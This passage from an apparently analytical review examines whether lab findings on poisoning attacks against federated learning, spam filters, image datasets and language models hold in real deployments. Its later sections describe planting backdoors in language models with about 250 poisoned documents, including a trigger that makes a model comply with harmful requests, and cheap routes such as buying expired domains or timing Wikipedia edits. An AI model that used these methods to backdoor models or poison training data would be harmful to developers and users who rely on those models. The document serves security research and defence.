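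These re-runs don't show that the trimmed mean would fail on phones. Khan and colleagues used at most 300 clients and kept the usual 20% of malicious clients, a share they called unreasonable in practice. In earlier tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the trimmed mean lost about a point at most when the percentage of malicious clients was realistic and the population was larger. Khan and colleagues' 2025 paper widens the review to six kinds of mistake, including the type of federated learning simulated and how researchers measure results, but it keeps the 20% setting so its results can be compared with earlier work.

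Testing practice has changed slowly. In their review, Raj P V and colleagues report that most testing still relies on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most studies try only one kind of uneven data, usually a simple class imbalance in images, even though the same defence can behave very differently with another kind. They recommend varying how uneven the data is and letting it change over time. The review's chapter on evaluation doesn't discuss how many clients researchers simulate or what share of them is malicious, the two assumptions that matter most for phones.

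### Rankings that change with the conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of defences so far. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms and either similar or uneven data, for 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks used model poisoning to lower accuracy. The other seven, mostly backdoors, were meant to cause particular errors.

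The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the model poisoning attacks. The FLAME defence groups updates by direction, keeps the largest group, clips the updates in it and adds noise.

| Defence | One step, similar data | One step, uneven data | Several steps, similar data | Several steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Norm bounding | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
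| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

Whether DnC or norm bounding looks better can depend on which setting a paper tests. When clients take one step per round, DnC beats norm bounding by more than nine points if their data is similar, but loses by eleven if it is uneven. When clients take several steps, as they do in deployed systems, DnC is ahead with both kinds of data.

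The ranking of defences also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, plain averaging did better against model poisoning than Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, scoring 62.4% on average compared with 56 to 59%. On CIFAR-10, all four did better than plain averaging. Bucketing came last on both datasets, well below no defence, which suggests that the grouping compromise works poorly, at least in small populations with many attackers.

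Norm bounding was weak against targeted attacks. On MNIST, these succeeded 75.6% of the time against norm bounding and 76.7% against plain averaging. Multi-Krum reduced the success rate to 32.5% on MNIST and 8.6% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust had the lowest rate on MNIST, at 18.8%, but its rate on CIFAR-10 was 46.3%. The result for norm bounding depends on the chosen limit, though, as it did in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

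Averages across attacks can also mislead, because an attacker will choose whichever attack works best. If a defence keeps accuracy at 80% against seven attacks but lets it fall to 10% against the eighth, its average is about 71%. That is slightly higher than the average for a defence that keeps accuracy at 70% against all eight, but the second defence is much safer because no attack in the set pushes accuracy below 70%.

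Like earlier work, the benchmark uses small populations of clients. Every client takes part in every round, and the test that varies the share of attackers starts at 10%, or 5 of 50 clients. When the share rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust and DnC lost about one point of accuracy under model poisoning, and Krum lost about 35 points. Krum's loss is expected, because its guarantee doesn't cover 24 attackers among 50 clients. The rankings may be informative for a consortium, but they are weak evidence about how defences would rank on phones, where a round of thousands of clients may contain one attacker or none.

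### Attacks built for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, like the optimised attacks that search for the most harmful update a rule will still accept.

A test against older attacks can't replace this search. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of attacks that a paper tried and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks open to the attacker, then

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\text{accuracy}(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{T}}\text{accuracy}(a).$$

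The tested attacks $\mathcal{T}$ give only an upper limit on the model's worst-case performance. Its true worst-case performance could be far lower, particularly if every attack in $\mathcal{T}$ is older than the defence and the defence's designers knew what to guard against. An adaptive test is better evidence, but it still depends on how hard the researchers tried to break their own defence.

Backdoor attacks have adapted in the same way. Many defences are designed to detect the large updates produced when an attacker trains on poisoned examples and scales up the result. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, designed an attack that does neither and instead inserts the backdoor by reversing the signs of a small proportion of the model's weights. It also adjusts the trigger and the model together so that they fit each other. They tested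 it against recent defences from three major categories. Newer rules that combine clipping with filtering have also proved vulnerable to attackers who optimise against both.

None of the 15 attacks in the 2025 benchmark specifically targets FLTrust, DnC or FLAME, the three defences that Zhang and colleagues rate most highly. By contrast, the benchmark's version of the attack by Fang and colleagues targets Krum, and the attack in *A Little Is Enough* was designed to defeat Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. DnC also comes from the same 2021 paper as two of the attacks, so its designers knew about them. The newer defences may be better, but part of their lead may exist only because they didn't face attacks designed to beat them.

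Adapting an attack is harder on a phone than in a simulation, partly because the search takes time. In the benchmark, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as normal training. If an honest phone needs ten seconds to train, the attack would take about 16 minutes, four times the limit in Meta's system. A faster computer would help the attacker only if it could pass as a phone.

### Is a simple defence enough?

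There is a good case for using simple defences against untargeted attacks on a keyboard with millions of verified phones. Norm bounding kept losses to about a point at realistic percentages, needs one pass over the updates, and doesn't discard updates just because they point in an unusual direction. More elaborate rules had almost no damage left to prevent, and they would require the server to see individual updates, which means giving up some privacy or moving the training into protected hardware. But this case assumes that something enforces the norm limit, whether attestation, a proof like *RoFL*'s or a server that does the clipping itself.

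Dao and colleagues also recommended simple measures after finding that some backdoor defences greatly reduced accuracy or slowed aggregation. The measures are a low server learning rate and a large pool of clients from which the server selects only a small share, and both are compatible with secure aggregation. A lower learning rate shrinks the attacker's contribution along with everyone else's, but it also slows training. Without clipping, it doesn't help against model replacement, because the attacker can use a larger scaling factor. A large pool helps only if the attacker can't add clients as fast as the operator does.

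Backdoors are the best argument for stronger defences. In the benchmark, Multi-Krum reduced them a great deal, while norm bounding barely did. However, attackers made up a much larger share of each round in the benchmark than anyone is likely to control on phones, and nobody has shown that Multi-Krum's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks when one update in 6,500 carries a backdoor. Multi-Krum might also discard updates from the honest clients who could correct a rare error, since their data is unusual too.

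Khan and colleagues, two of whom had earlier called large-scale federated learning highly robust, warn that attackers can effectively poison the many small and medium-sized applications that developers build with public software. Defences are also easier to use in these smaller systems. With 50 clients, comparing every pair of updates takes a fraction of a second, and the members of a consortium may agree to let the server see their updates. They could also pool a small clean dataset for FLTrust. For a consortium of hospitals, the main risk is that a robust rule will treat a hospital with unusual patients as an attacker. They can check for this beforehand by running the rule without any attacker and measuring the model's accuracy at each hospital.

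Raj P V and colleagues recommend carefully chosen combinations of defences instead of a single one. They warn that each layer adds its own thresholds, which are hard to coordinate and can overburden weak devices. A combination needs its own adaptive test, because an attacker who knows all the layers can look for an update that passes them all.

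## Does the same gap appear in other research on attacks against machine learning?

The same gap appears in other research on attacks against machine learning, but idealised assumptions don't always exaggerate the danger. Real attackers usually have less access than researchers assume, and several well-known poisoning attacks mostly failed when other researchers changed ordinary details of the training. But attacks on models trained on web data turned out to be cheaper, and to need far less poisoned data, than earlier researchers had assumed.

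### Attacks on record

There appears to be no publicly confirmed poisoning of a deployed federated system. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, discusses cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. The cases come from academic research and industry reports as well as documented incidents, so a case isn't necessarily an attack on a working system.

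The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. An operator may never notice a backdoor or a small loss of accuracy, and one who did would have little reason to announce it. If ten attacks had succeeded and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Criminals may also have ignored federated systems because there was little money in attacking them, and that could change.

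Spam filters have a longer public record of attacks, because they learn from reports that anyone with an account can send. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

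These spammers poisoned training data, and they needed only a lot of accounts to do it, not the model or its training software. Bursztein describes busy black markets that sell accounts and internet addresses. He recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can contribute, comparing each new filter with the previous one, and requiring it to pass a fixed test that includes known attacks. Google's keyboard has measures similar to the first two. A fixed test would be harder to build for a federated system, because the operator can't look through users' data for examples of attacks.

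Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had studied this kind of attack in the laboratory. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they made a filter called SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, and found a way to make it block particular messages that the victim wanted. The Gmail attempts confirm that criminals try to poison filters, but not that controlling 1% of the training messages would be enough against Gmail, which combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations.

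A case from VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus programs, is harder to interpret. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants. Some variants wouldn't run but still received the ransomware label. Developers train malware detectors on labels from VirusTotal, so these files could end up in their training data.

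Broken files labeled as ransomware would probably do little harm. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a more dangerous version, in which the attacker adds tiny malicious-looking patterns to harmless apps. Antivirus programs then label the apps as malware, and those false labels can poison detectors that learn from them. This was a research demonstration rather than a recorded crime.

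Lists of "real-world" attacks often mix genuine attacks with academic tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The paper's categories include attacks that wouldn't achieve anything a real attacker wants, attacks that ordinary security measures would largely prevent, and tests by academics who meant no harm. But *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that poisoning and evasion both occur in practice. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, rather than the model, so that the model misjudges it.

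### Attackers who guess

Researchers often plan an evasion attack by computing a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the model's answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do the same. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar, where participants from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

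The team, which included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that have been known for decades.

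This sample could easily have missed gradient attacks. It contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a very successful attack would make it classify a fake page as genuine with high confidence. Pages altered with the help of gradients also aren't labeled as such. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, and write that perhaps they do.

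The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that a spammer has to get past. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, such as sending thousands of test messages to see which get through, and don't necessarily use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so the spammer may not know which message caused a reaction or whether a model was involved.

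A hidden model is harder to evade but not necessarily harder to poison. The security company Kaspersky explains on its Securelist site that attackers can't interact directly with one of its spam models because the model is only a component of a larger system. Kaspersky therefore considers poisoning far more dangerous to that model than evasion.

The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few test queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on gradients. If time matters to an attacker, the third-placed team arguably had the better attack, but researchers who count only queries would rank it lower.

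Apruzzese and colleagues also examined the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. The researchers want studies to describe attacks on whole systems rather than on models alone, and to state what the attacks cost.

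Others have since used their finding to argue against resource-intensive defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't normally see such a system's gradients or send it test queries, and the paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks therefore take more resources than they are worth.

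That argument works only if attackers without gradients are much weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes that an attacker could imitate a gradient attack by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Criminals already do something similar. Bursztein describes underground services that let customers test malicious files against all antivirus software before using them.

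The finding about gradients also doesn't apply to federated learning on phones. An attacker who has broken into a phone selected for training has both the current model and software that computes gradients, which an outsider attacking a phishing detector lacks. The argument about cost applies better, because controlling many phones is expensive.

### What outsiders can change

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the access that researchers assume with the access that companies allow. They surveyed 271 people who work with machine learning, about half of whom had models in production. They asked what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with published research on six kinds of attack.

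For poisoning, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. But about 42% of those who reported no outside access took at least 1% of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it.

Grosse and colleagues used this public share to estimate how much training data an attacker could alter:

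| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that assume the attacker alters this share | Backdoor papers that assume it | Practitioners with this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

The last two percentages are estimates because the survey used different ranges and about a fifth of the participants didn't answer. Most papers studied the range that was rarest in practice. In this respect they resemble the untargeted federated studies.

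The real mismatch is probably larger than the table suggests. If a company takes 60% of its data from the web, an attacker would have to alter every website involved to control all of that 60%, so the public share is only an upper limit on what an outsider could change this way. But the survey asked about access that companies allow, so it leaves out intruders and dishonest employees. Nearly half of the participants also took models from third parties and trained them further, and an attacker who poisoned one of those models wouldn't need access to the company's own data.

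The survey found a similar pattern for evasion. Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as many attacks require. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model. Companies also tended to allow outsiders no test queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the most common range among studies that assumed a definite number.

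Grosse and colleagues found the access needed for each of the six attacks somewhere in their sample, and they don't conclude that any of the attacks is imaginary. Their evidence is about how common the conditions are, and it comes from people describing their own systems, mostly at companies based in Europe and North America.

### Old attacks in a common test

An attack's success can depend on how the victim trains the model, as well as on the attacker's access. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four attacks on image classifiers under roughly the original conditions, then changed those conditions one at a time.

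One of the attacks, feature collision, shows why small changes matter. The attacker wants the model to mistake a particular picture of an aeroplane, $x_t$, for a frog. Starting from an ordinary picture of a frog, $x_b$, the attacker looks for an altered picture $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the model's internal description of a picture. The first term makes the altered frog resemble the aeroplane to the model. The second, with a weight of $\beta$, keeps it looking like a frog to a person. Someone then adds the picture to the training data with the correct label, "frog", and the model learns to give the same answer for the aeroplane. But a different model has a different $f$, so the two pictures may no longer look alike to it.

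Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but only 51% of the time under more common training practices, which included randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures. Its success rate fell to 7% if the victim's camera captured the aeroplane in mirror image. Another attack, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19% under the more common training practices. Hidden trigger, a backdoor attack, fell from 69% to 18% on a widely used type of network. Some of the original researchers had run as few as ten trials or always used the same two classes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that results varied greatly with the choice of classes.

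They then built a common test and added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. In the table, "fine-tuned" means that the victim adapted an existing clean model using poisoned data:

| Attack | Original conditions | Fine-tuned, attacker knows the model | Fine-tuned, model unknown | Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
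| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% | 32% |

The two fine-tuning columns also use CIFAR-10. The drops from the original conditions aren't due to realism alone, because the common test also gave some attackers a smaller budget. Feature collision, for example, had 50 poisoned pictures in its original setting and 25 in this one. The test also limited how much attackers could alter a picture, after Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed that some supposedly natural-looking poisons were visibly distorted.

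The newer attacks are a reason not to dismiss the danger of poisoning as purely an artefact of bad experiments. Witches' Brew worked in about a quarter to a third of trials when the victim trained a model from scratch, where the four older attacks almost always failed. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many methods pose no practical threat, but that some recent ones should worry practitioners.

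They also questioned the usual practice of measuring an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed a lot, with no consistent trend, so results from a small dataset didn't predict results from a larger one.

### Sixty dollars of expired addresses

In the studies so far, researchers mostly assumed that attackers could do more than they realistically can. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can easily insert examples into a huge dataset. Hundreds of papers had assumed this without explaining how, and the assumption had sounded just as generous to the attacker.

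Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever wants to train a model downloads the pictures from those addresses. The pictures can change after the list is compiled. When a website closes and its domain name expires, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new pictures with the old captions.

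Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker who spent $60 on domain names could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Earlier attacks on this kind of data often needed only 0.01%, though in some of them the attacker could also change the captions, which the owner of a domain name can't do.

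Their other attack targets Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its articles that developers use for training. Editors typically remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a copy. But Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a given article will be copied and insert false text just beforehand. The text then stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor removes it from the website moments later.

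Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggested this might be partly because nobody had shown how to carry one out. The lack of attacks may therefore last only until someone publishes a cheap method. The researchers informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as pictures their owners have resized.

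### The same 250 documents

Researchers had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of a large language model's training data, such as 0.1%. The largest models train on so much text that even a small percentage is an enormous amount, so attacks on them looked the least practical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

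The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean data and using three random seeds for each setting.

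With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and the models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two ways of measuring the attack can be compared directly:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents at 0.1% of the tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
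| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 154,800 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of about 600. It was also wrong about how that number changes as the training set grows. If an attack always takes 250 documents, a larger training set doesn't protect the model, and it gives the attacker more places to insert them.

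A percentage is the right measure when honest contributions dilute malicious ones. In a plain average of clipped updates, doubling the number of honest clients roughly halves the influence of a small group of attackers. A backdoor in a language model is different, probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text to learn the backdoor, because the attack was less efficient when each of those steps contained many poisoned examples.

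In another experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests and used poisoned examples to make it comply if a trigger followed the request.

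The experiments still leave out parts of a real attack. The researchers chose gibberish output because they could measure it during training, but it is less useful to an attacker than most other behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned samples needed might not stay constant for much larger models.

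Grosse and colleagues' survey showed that researchers overstated how much data attackers can usually reach, but these results show that, for this kind of backdoor, researchers also overstated how much attackers need. Even if only 1% of a company's training data comes from public sources, that would be thousands of times more than the attack on the largest model required, so the company could be wrong to feel safe.

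This does not establish, however, that 250 phones could put a backdoor in a keyboard. The smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained was 60 times the size of the largest that Google has trained in its new protected-hardware system. Google also clips each person's contribution and adds noise to hide it, and Souly and colleagues did neither. The closest federated experiment, by Wen and colleagues, is evidence against that possibility, because the same number of malicious updates took longer to insert a backdoor when rounds were large.

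## When can a conclusion from an idealised study be carried over?

Whether a finding transfers depends partly on what it claims. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single all-knowing client can make plain averaging fail. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how much accuracy simulated models lost when malicious clients were rare, and they write that their results "directly contradict" earlier papers in which plain averaging fails with a single compromised client. The disagreement is smaller than that wording suggests, because the proof shows that the attack is possible but doesn't establish how much accuracy will be lost, so a small measured loss doesn't refute it.

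Research on attacks and defences makes five kinds of claim, and each requires something different of the deployed system:

| Claim | Example | What must be true of the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is possible | One client can insert a backdoor | The attacker can do everything the study's attacker did, and no safeguard that the study left out stops the attack |
| A guarantee holds up to a stated attacker strength | Krum tolerates one attacker among ten clients | Attackers are no stronger than stated, honest clients meet the proof's conditions, and the server runs the rule as described |
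| The damage has a given size | An attack lowers accuracy by ten points | Everything that affects the size matches the study, or someone knows how the size changes |
| One method beats another | DnC is more accurate than norm bounding | The differences from the study don't reverse the order |
| A defence is sufficient | Norm bounding is enough for a keyboard | No attack open to a real attacker does more damage than the operator can accept |

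### What each claim needs

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, but only for attackers with at least the same access. The evidence is best when researchers study the real system, as Carlini and colleagues did when they checked the prices of expired domain names. Their work leaves little doubt that an attacker could have bought access this way. The claim that an attacker could then corrupt a model by replacing the images on those domains rests on other experiments, so a conclusion that combines the two holds only if both are correct.

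*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes poisoning as difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Gmail's spam filter, VirusTotal and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users corrupted it in less than a day. All three kept learning from new submissions after their release, so attackers could send them poisoned examples while they were running. A federated system gives attackers a similar opening if it keeps training on new data and anyone can join.

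Idealised assumptions work well for guarantees, because a guarantee against strong attackers also covers weak ones. But a true guarantee can still be of little use. For example, the weakest of the published privacy guarantees for Google's keyboard models rules out very little.

Claims about the size of the damage are the hardest to carry over, because almost any detail can change it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give an example from malware detection in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They trained a detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. The first figure was higher because the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

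The size of an effect can still carry over if researchers know which quantity controls it. When the server clips updates and weights clients equally, that quantity is the percentage of clients that are malicious, so percentages are a good basis for extrapolation. They work badly for undefended averaging and for backdoors in language models, where the number of malicious contributions matters more.

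The ranking of two defences can hold under new conditions even when their measured effects change. If both perform five points worse on a harder dataset, the original figures are wrong for that dataset but the order stays the same. The order reverses only if the new conditions affect one method much more than the other, as uneven data did with DnC and norm bounding when clients took one training step per round.

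A ranking can also mislead if it leaves out a simple method that performs better. Arp and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier outperformed VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in code, on the dataset published with the network. Researchers who propose a new aggregation rule should likewise compare it with norm bounding, not just with other complicated rules.

A defence is sufficient only if it works against every attack a real attacker could carry out, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Whether it is sufficient also depends on how much damage is acceptable, which Vassilev and colleagues leave each organisation to decide. They warn that motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation by optimising their attacks to pass its test, and that clipping and differential privacy offer only partial protection.

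Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that simple defences are enough for very large populations of phones. Their case depends on attackers controlling too few clients to succeed. Vassilev and colleagues say that untargeted model poisoning usually requires control of a large percentage of clients.

### Two directions of error

Let $A$ be the set of attacks that a real attacker could carry out, $T$ the attacks in $A$ that researchers have tried, and $S$ a larger set that also includes attacks requiring unrealistic access. For any one system,

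$$\max_{a\in T}\text{damage}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}\text{damage}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in S}\text{damage}(a).$$

The operator wants to know the middle quantity. A study with generous assumptions instead measures the one on the right, which can be far larger. A realistic test measures the one on the left. Even if every known attack fails in such a test, a better attacker might do more damage.

In the long training test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, older attacks did more damage against norm bounding than the new attack they introduced. If they had tested only the new attack, norm bounding would have looked safer than it was.

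Most attack experiments with generous assumptions don't measure the right-hand quantity either, because researchers try only a few of the attacks in $S$. A study might give the attacker 20% of the clients but have them only flip labels. It would then overstate the attacker's access and understate their skill, and the result wouldn't show which error was larger.

A study can also overstate or understate the risk because of what it assumes about the system. It overstates the risk if it leaves out the server's clipping, and understates it if it assumes that every phone, even a compromised one, clips its own update.

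Laboratory conditions often make defences look good. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits, and more than half gave too little attention to attacks on the learning system itself. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 92% of those who responded agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is common in the field.

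Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against a related mistake in research on large language models: taking better average results as evidence that the worst case has improved. Newer models may resist typical attacks better than their predecessors, but most still produce harmful answers under a strong attack.

### Twenty hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model to read scans. All of them take part in every round, the server weights them equally, and an attacker controls the training software at one. The table compares this with a keyboard system in which 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round includes 6,500:

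| | Phones | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of clients | 0.01% | 5% |
| Rounds that include an attacker | About 48% | 100% |
| Weight of one malicious update | 1/6,500 | 1/20 |
| Largest average shift per round, with updates clipped to length $\tau$ | $0.0002\tau$ | $0.1\tau$ |

Random selection doesn't protect the hospitals, because the server selects all of them in every round. A reader couldn't tell this from the percentage of malicious clients alone. If a server drew 20 clients at random from a large population in which 5% were malicious, 36% of rounds would include no attacker.

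With clipping, the compromised hospital can shift the model 500 times as far per round as the malicious phones can on average. An attacker who pushed in the same direction for 100 rounds could move the model by up to $10\tau$ if the honest updates didn't correct it. Without clipping, the attacker could multiply one update by 20 and replace the model.

If the server weights hospitals by their number of scans, and the compromised hospital has ten times as many as each of the others, its weight rises from 5% to 34% and its clipped update can shift the average by up to $0.69\tau$.

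With one attacker among 20 clients, Krum's guarantee holds only if the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient is less than about 15% of the gradient's length. Updates from a children's hospital and a hospital with mostly elderly patients are unlikely to be that similar.

Some findings from earlier studies apply to the hospitals. Bhagoji and colleagues' lone attacker among ten clients was in much the same position as someone who controls one hospital's training software, so that person could probably plant a specific error in an undefended model. But the study's success rates on pictures of clothing are a poor guide to success rates on scans. The consortium experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues doesn't help assess this attack, because it tested false records rather than forged updates.

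The answer therefore depends mainly on whether an attacker could plausibly gain control of a hospital's training software. If the probability of this during the project is $q$ for each hospital, and the hospitals are independent, the probability that it happens to at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^{20}.$$

The probability that it happens to at least one is 2% for $q=0.1\%$ and 18% for $q=1\%$. The probability that it happens to two or more is 1.7% when $q=1\%$, so a defence against a single attacker would cover most cases. These values of $q$ are illustrative, and contracts may lower the true value.

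The hospitals may not be independent. If they all install training software from the same supplier, an intruder there could control all 20, and no aggregation rule works without honest updates. Vassilev and colleagues say that attacks through the source code of such software remain hard to prevent. The consortium would probably learn more by checking who can change that software than by running another simulation with thousands of phones.

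### Describing the system and pricing the attacker

Researchers who want their conclusions to carry over should first state what the study is for. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks, to study vulnerabilities in real systems and to advance scientific understanding, and they want every paper to be explicit about which it serves. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes a similar distinction between protecting a system from a real attacker and using robustness to measure progress in machine learning. Blanchard and colleagues could prove their theorem without describing any particular system, but a researcher making a claim about phone keyboards needs to describe the keyboard system.

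Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A federated study should also state $N$ and $n$, how the server selects and weights clients, how often a client can take part, what enforces clipping, and which versions of the model reach users, so that operators can see where their own systems differ from the one studied.

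The access a study gives the attacker should depend on how hard that access is to get. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker practical. One poisons data in advance without seeing the model, while the other controls the client's software, sees the current model and adapts the attack during training. Breaking into software and supplying bad data are not equally hard, so a study shouldn't use a single value of $M$ for both.

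If preparation costs $F$ and each malicious client costs $c$, a budget of $B$ pays for

$$m=\frac{B-F}{c}$$

malicious clients. For example, an attacker with $1 million who spends half of it on engineers can buy 20,000 phones at $25 each. Their share of clients depends on the size of the population, so researchers who report damage for a range of budgets make it possible for operators of large and small systems to use the same study.

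In practice, what counts as "sufficient" also depends on how much effort an attack takes. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release is worthwhile even when it can't rule out every attack, because once known attacks are closed off, the remaining ones may demand more effort than would-be attackers are willing or able to make. They add that organisations may need other precautions where the stakes are high.

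### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers should vary $M$, $n$ and the differences among clients separately. Chen and colleagues changed data, computing power and connections at the same time, so we can't tell from their comparison which of the three weakened the attacks.

Two settings for each difference give eight combinations. Testing all eight would show whether, for instance, slow devices matter only when the data is uneven. A smaller plan needs four tests, one under ideal conditions and one for each change alone, but it would miss effects that appear only when changes are combined.

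To isolate the effect of round size, researchers should hold $M$ fixed and let the number of malicious updates grow with $n$, which Wen and colleagues did not do.
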